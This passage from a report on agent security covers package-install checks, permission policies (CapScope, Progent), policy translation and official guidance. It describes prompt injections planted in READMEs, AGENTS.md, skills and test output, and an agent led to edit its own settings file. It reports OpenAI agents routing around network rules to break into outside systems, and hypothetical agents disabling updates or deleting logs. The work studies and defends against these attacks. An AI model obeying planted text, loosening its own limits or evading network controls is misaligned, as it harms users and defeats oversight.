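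None of these instructions helped with the flawed version, even though one agent remarked that that version was quite old. The version-specific instruction did raise Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals from 2 in 10 runs to 10 in 10. But that experiment used a different model and only one package, so it doesn't show that the Codex models would have improved as much.

So a user would have to anticipate each kind of problem and mention it in the instructions. The agent would also read those instructions alongside the setup document, which, if hostile, could contain text meant to counteract them. Bagmar and Saraf leave testing this for later work.

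### A check that runs before installation

Bagmar and Saraf's pre-install check is a Python program of about 400 lines that Claude Code runs before each command. It doesn't depend on the model. If the command installs a Python package, the program checks the package's name, age, source and version, and looks inside any dependency list the command uses. If it finds a problem, it blocks the command and gives the agent the reason. The agent can then correct the command or ask the user.

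The program caught 10 of the 11 scenarios it was meant to cover. It missed the error message that recommended an extra package, because the package was real, was on the official registry, and nothing in the command looked wrong. All nine pairings of harness and model had refused that package in every run, but none had refused the flawed versions, which the program caught by looking them up. In theory, any of the nine pairings would therefore have covered all 11 scenarios with the program's help.

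Bagmar and Saraf built the program for these scenarios, so its result of 10 out of 11 shows that it works as designed but doesn't show that it would catch most attacks. They didn't test it against an attacker who knew the rules and changed tactics. The program reads the installation command, so it can miss packages that some tools install without naming them there. They recommend that a finished version examine every package the computer is about to install.

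Even so, the program has an advantage over prompting because it runs every time and a persuasive README can't make it skip a rule. It uses much the same information as existing audit tools, but those normally run only after installation.

### False alarms and approval prompts

Bagmar and Saraf ran the program's name and source checks on the 1,000 most-downloaded packages on Python's main registry. The checks wrongly flagged five (0.5%) because each name was one letter away from another popular package's. Bad packages may be far rarer than that, so most warnings could still be false.

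Suppose that 1 in 10,000 installations is bad, the program catches every bad one, and it wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. In 10,000 installations, it would then raise one true alarm and about 50 false ones (9,999 × 0.005). These assumptions are only for illustration, since nobody has measured how often agents try to install bad packages. The result changes a lot if bad packages are more common:

| Assumed share of bad installations | True alarms per 10,000 installations | False alarms per 10,000 installations | False alarms for each true one |
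| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | About 50 | About 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | About 50 | About 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | About 50 | About 0.5 |

In the first row, a user who approved every flagged installation would be right about 98% of the time, and so could learn to stop reading the prompts. But the program still compares well with a harness that asks about every installation, which would show the user 10,000 prompts, of which one mattered. The program would show about 51, each with a specific reason, such as a name that closely resembles a more popular one.

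The calculation also assumes that people install the 1,000 packages equally often. The same five packages would cause the false alarms every time, so a company could remove nearly all of these alarms in this example by approving each package once, for a particular name and source. Other packages might cause more false alarms. The 0.5% doesn't include warnings about new packages, flawed versions, or legitimate extra registries.

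Approval prompts could also depend on how thoroughly someone has checked a skill. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) criticises harnesses that trust a skill because it has a signature and a general clearance. It proposes asking a person before every irreversible action by an unverified skill. A verified skill would need approval only for actions outside its declared list. Users would see fewer prompts, and the remaining ones would be more likely to matter.

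### One hardening guide, seven checks

Suppose a dental practice wants an agent to help with its appointment spreadsheets. The office manager visits the website of the agent's maker and finds a guide to securing the agent. It says to turn on the sandbox, allow access to only three websites and install a logging package. The guide's author wrote it for a rented test server with nothing private on it, so it also says to let the agent read the whole home folder.

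Suppose the manager's IT supplier runs every check on the guide and the package it recommends. This is optimistic, because few guides are signed.

| Check | Result | What it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name and publisher | The maker published the guide, and the package name is correct | Authenticity |
| Allowed sources | The website and the registry are both on the supplier's list | Authenticity, in part |
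| Fingerprint | The guide matches the copy that the supplier saved last month | Integrity |
| Signature | The maker signed this exact guide | Authenticity and integrity |
| Build attestation | The package came from the maker's public source code | Authenticity and integrity of the package, not the guide |
| Freshness and revocation | The guide is current, and the package has no known flaws | Soundness, in part |
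| Content review | A scanner finds no malicious instructions or code | Soundness, in part |

The guide passes every check. Its author was honest, nobody altered the text, and the advice was reasonable for the server it was written for. But if the agent follows the guide on the reception computer, it will be able to read every patient record in the home folder.

Good advice can also fail these checks. A dentist might post a copy of the guide on a forum, with the last step changed so that the agent can read only the appointments folder. The copy would fail the publisher, fingerprint and signature checks, but it would be better advice for this computer. The supplier would still be right to distrust it until someone had read it, because a copy with a harmful change would fail the same checks.

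Someone has to compare the guide's effects with the practice's needs to find out whether it is sound for the practice. The supplier could apply the guide to a spare computer with a made-up patient record in the home folder, then ask the agent to open the record. The agent would be able to open it even if the guide were authentic and unaltered from the maker's version.

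## Who should be able to change an agent's security settings?

The dental practice's IT supplier can find the bad step in the guide by testing it on a spare computer. This test protects the patient records only if the agent can't apply the guide to the reception computer first. Computer scientists have worked since the 1970s on stopping programs from changing their own limits, and much of that work applies to agents.

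### A check that the agent can't alter

Operating systems run many programs that nobody fully trusts. Software called a reference monitor sits between each program and the things it could damage. When a program tries to open a file, for example, the monitor compares the request with a security policy, which lists what the program may do, and allows or blocks the request. The monitor has to check every request, and the programs it checks must be unable to alter it or its policy. It also has to be simple enough for people to verify that it works.

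With an agent, the model is the untrusted program, the harness contains the monitor, and the security settings are the policy. An agent that can write to its settings can therefore rewrite the policy that restricts it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph. In 2025, their co-author Johann Rehberger showed that a prompt injection could make Amp edit its own settings file, allowing an attacker to run code on the programmer's computer. The researchers recommend making such files read-only for the agent and having a person approve any change.

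Locked settings don't help if the agent can get around the monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an incident during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, when some of the models' safeguards were off. Network rules restricted the agents' direct connections to the internet, but the agents could still use a shared package download service that could contact outside sites on their behalf. Without direction from an outside attacker, they then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

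A second language model that reviews requests, like the one that handles approvals in Claude Code, is too complex to verify. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if it refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. Such a reviewer is still useful as an extra layer, but it shouldn't be the settings' only protection.

### Four sources for a policy

Even a perfect monitor has to get its policy from somewhere. The developer of a phone app can list its permissions in advance because the app always does the same few jobs, but an agent's job changes with every request. For example, an agent needs write permission to comment on an entry in a bug tracker, but only read permission to summarize the same entry.

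Christodorescu and colleagues classify existing defences partly by where each one gets its policy. A person can write the rules in advance, or software can derive them from the user's task, from policy documents or from the agent's full context. Among the systems they compare, the user's task is the most common source, and only one system uses the full context.

| Source of the policy | Main advantage | What it exposes |
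| --- | --- | --- |
| An administrator | Web pages can't influence it directly | Configuration mistakes, and permissions broad enough for every task |
| The user's request | It is trusted and specific to the task | Gaps in the request, which a model has to fill by guessing |
| Trusted documents, such as a company's security policy | Someone has already worked out detailed rules | Errors in the documents, and mistakes about which ones deserve trust |
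| Everything the agent has read | It includes what the agent learns along the way | Anyone who can write a page that the agent reads can influence the policy |

For many ordinary tasks, an agent's security settings can be based on the user's request. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a security policy from the request alone, before the agent had read anything else. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections in tasks such as banking and email, this reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%, and the agent did its tasks about as well as before.

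Setup guides make it harder to decide what permissions an agent should have. A request to install a program "as the guide describes" doesn't list the permissions needed, because they are in the guide. A policy based on the request alone may be too narrow to finish the job, or so broad that it allows almost any step in the guide. Trusting the guide would solve this, but it would also let the guide's author decide what the agent may do, and a valid signature doesn't justify that much trust. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation could support slightly wider permissions, but only if an existing policy authorises them.

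### CapScope: permissions that a README can't reach

Bouras and colleagues built a system called CapScope, which gets its policy from the user's request and treats READMEs, instruction files and skills as untrusted. It works in four steps:

1. Before the agent opens any project file, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
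2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and freezes it as a ceiling for the whole task. The harness stores this ceiling where the model can't read or change it.
3. When the main agent hands part of the job to a helper agent, the helper gets permissions for that part only, and never more than the ceiling allows.
4. The harness checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

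Each permission, or capability, is a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is a type of effect (reading, writing or running a command) and *φ* is a test of the call's arguments, such as whether a file is in a certain folder. A capability covers a call to tool *t* with arguments *a* if *t* has effect *e* and *φ*(*a*) is true. The harness blocks any call that no capability covers, without judging whether the text that prompted it was malicious.

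Giving each helper agent separate permissions matters because one may read hostile text while another needs the access an attacker wants to exploit. For example, a helper that runs a project's tests may read output containing a planted instruction to change the source code. It can't make that change, because only the helper that fixes the bug has permission to write there.

The researchers tested this on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted an instruction in one of five places: a README, an AGENTS.md file, a skill, a code comment or the test output. The instruction called for an action that might be normal in other maintenance work but wasn't needed to fix the bug. They ran each combination of project and location three times, which gave 75 runs for each type of policy.

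| Policy | Planted action carried out | Bug repaired | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list hardly helped, because it covered familiar dangers and the planted actions looked like everyday project work. CapScope didn't make the model more suspicious. The model tried to carry out the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, but the harness blocked nearly all of those attempts.

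All three attacks that got through came from AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues explain that a helper can receive wider permissions than its job needs, and that planted text can influence how the main agent describes that job. The ceiling still limits the damage, but it can't prevent misuse of a permission that the task requires.

CapScope made the agents less useful mainly by slowing them down. Agents restricted by CapScope repaired four fewer bugs than unrestricted agents, but a missing permission caused only two of their seven failures. In three others, the agents had fixed the bug but ran out of time. The average run took more than twice as long as without restrictions, partly because agents kept trying after being blocked. A user could have stopped these attempts or approved a missing permission, but the researchers turned approvals off for the test.

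These results are promising, but the researchers tested only one model, qwen3.5-flash, on small repairs, and didn't test installations. They also warn that a permitted command can run untrusted code, as a test command does when it loads the project's files. Installation commands can too, so a user who installs software with CapScope would still need a sandbox.

### Turning a written policy into rules

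Most security guides and company policies are written in ordinary prose, which a reference monitor can't enforce. A language model can translate them into formal rules, but those rules may look correct and still fail to protect anything.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) tests how well a model can translate 372 written statements about who may do what into Rego, a language for rules that ordinary software can enforce. When the model was simply asked to translate each statement, only 15.3% of the results were correct. The paper's own system breaks each statement into parts, such as the person, the action and any conditions, and checks those parts against a list of valid terms. It then generates the rule and tests it. With this system, 50.3% of the results were correct.

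To pass, a rule had to compile, satisfy a style checker, permit a request that it should permit and block one that it should block, so some of the failures may have been harmless. Others would matter a lot. A model might turn a ban into code that runs without error but bans nothing, or turn permission for a patient's assigned nurse into permission for every nurse. Simple prompting handled bans correctly in 37.5% of cases, compared with 87.5% for the full system. The researchers acknowledge that passing their tests doesn't prove that a rule matches the original statement in every situation.

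Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, add two kinds of reviewer. One is ordinary software that checks for invalid syntax, contradictions and rules with no effect. The other is a language model that compares the rules with the original text. The model that generated the rules revises them in response to both.

They applied this to an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Other researchers had already coded 23 of the rules by hand. In 300 recorded runs of ordinary tasks where the hand-coded rules found no violations, the generated rules would have blocked 167, including 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. This shows that the generated rules covered more of the policy, but not that the agent was safer and still useful. The study didn't measure whether agents could still do their work. Two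 of the rules that were triggered most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before any change. These rules are reasonable for a hospital, but an agent has to be designed to follow them. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly strict policies lead developers to turn protection off.

A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, can check rules more thoroughly than a few tests can. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts rules from tool descriptions, examples of normal work and earlier failures, and people specify security requirements that the rules must not violate. The solver then searches for a situation and a decision that fit the rules but break a requirement. If it finds such a case, the model revises the rules. If there are none, administrators review the rules and the system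 freezes them.

Verifying the rules can rule out a violation in every situation the system can describe. But a language model has to supply some of the facts while the agent works, such as whether an address came from an untrusted page. If it gets a fact wrong, the verified rules can still lead to the wrong decision.

Even a perfect translation of an unsafe guide produces unsafe rules. Translating the dental practice's guide, for example, would produce a rule that lets the agent read the whole home folder, including the patient records. That rule would compile, contradict nothing and pass any test based on the guide. The solver would find the problem only if someone at the practice had specified, independently of the guide, that the agent must never read patient records.

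Checking whether a policy captures what people want is an open research problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. Accurately translating bad advice into a rule can also mean the advice is followed more consistently, because a monitor applies the rule every time, while a model reading the original careless sentence might ignore it or ask about it.

### Can an agent safely tighten its own settings?

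One appealing compromise is to let an agent tighten its own security settings but require outside approval to loosen them. Users would see fewer prompts than if every change needed approval, and a malicious page couldn't give the agent more power without anyone noticing.

Shi and colleagues built Progent around this rule. As the agent works, a model proposes changes to the policy. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a change from *P* to *P′* is a narrowing when *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. Progent applies narrowings automatically and treats every other change as an expansion that needs approval. Replacing one permitted website with another is therefore an expansion, even though the list stays the same length. A solver compares the two policies, so the agent can't get a change through by describing it as stricter.

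In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes needed approval. But the tests are weak evidence for the approval rule. Progent's main result, a fall in successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, came from a version that approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The initial policy alone had already reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. That result depends on the reviewer noticing what is wrong, and none of the 15 readers in the README study did.

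The bigger problem is that a stricter rule can make a computer less secure. Shi and colleagues call narrowing a rule safe because it only removes permissions. Narrowing does limit what the agent can do, but a computer's security also depends on certain jobs continuing to run.

| Stricter rule | Intended benefit | Possible harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block all outside connections | The agent can't send files away | The agent can't download security updates |
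| Stop the agent writing to the log folder | The agent can't alter its records | If the agent wrote those records itself, they stop |
| Lock the settings file | The agent can't loosen its limits | Upgrades fail, as SlowMist warns |

Every rule in the table would pass Progent's test as a narrowing of the agent's permissions. Removing a rule would count as an expansion, so an agent that had blocked its own updates would need approval to unblock them. A malicious or careless guide could cause this kind of damage without expanding the agent's access.

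One remedy would be to make a list, *R*, of the actions that must keep working. The harness would then accept an automatic change only when *R* ⊆ *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*). Progent could already do something similar, because it lets a person write fixed rules that take priority over the generated ones. A fixed rule that allows updates would stay in force after any later tightening. But someone would have to know in advance what belongs on the list, which would make the proposal much less simple.

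The comparison is also harder with real settings files than with Progent's rules. Deleting a line can loosen a policy if that line was a ban, and people can easily misread an option's effect, as Yan did with a Claude Code folder setting. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states the principle more carefully, saying that narrowing preserves earlier bans as long as the meaning of the rules and the software that enforces them stay the same. An option that turns off the sandbox changes the enforcement, so it shouldn't count as an ordinary rule change.

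It is reasonable to let an agent give up permissions for the rest of a task, because a mistaken restriction ends with the task. But a person should approve lasting changes to updates, logs, backups or the settings files, whether they tighten or loosen security.

### Managed settings in current harnesses

Claude Code lets an organisation set a security policy that users and agents can't change. According to Anthropic's documentation, an administrator's file can block access to particular files, turn off the mode that skips permission prompts, and make Claude Code ignore permission rules from user and project files. With that last option on, if an agent follows a guide and adds a permissive rule to a project, the rule has no effect. Administrators can also disable auto mode, in which a second model handles approvals. Anthropic's *server managed settings* describes how an organisation can send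 such settings to its users from an online console.

Claude Code has a further check for downloaded projects. According to Anthropic, if a project's shared settings file contains rules that grant permissions, those rules take effect only after the user trusts the folder. Rules in the user's personal project file skip this step unless the project supplied the file. The check protects users from a stranger's settings, but it isn't designed to detect a bad rule that users add themselves while following a guide.

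Codex also has a file of administrator requirements. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* is an online form that generates the file for either product. It could save an administrator a lot of work, but it is also a kind of setup document, and the harness will enforce whatever the administrator downloads from it.

These features suit companies better than individuals, because on a home computer the user is usually also the administrator and nobody else reviews the settings. An agent with full administrator rights, as in SlowMist's guide, may also be able to undo the protection.

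### Official guidance

The clearest official answer to who should control an agent's permissions is ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Australia's cyber security centre wrote it with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the UK's NCSC. CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced it on 1 May. Its advice for organisations includes the following:

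- agents should not change their own privileges;
- designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval;
- a person should approve costly or irreversible actions, such as deleting critical records;
- agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete them;
- operators should record changes to privileges and audit them regularly.

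In one of the agencies' examples, an agent whose task is to keep a system running as long as possible might turn off security updates to avoid restarts, with no attacker involved. In another, an agent that installs updates deletes firewall logs because someone outside the IT team asks it to and its permissions allow it.

The ban on agents changing their own privileges has no exception for changes that reduce them. But ASD's ACSC also recommends mechanisms that automatically restrict an agent when it behaves unexpectedly. So quickly restricting an agent is acceptable if something outside the agent does it under rules that people set beforehand. An agent that applies SlowMist's guide to itself doesn't meet that condition, even if every change it makes is an improvement.

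The agencies base this advice on security practice and don't report tests of how well each measure works on agents. They also recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, which would probably rule out work on a dental practice's appointment spreadsheets.
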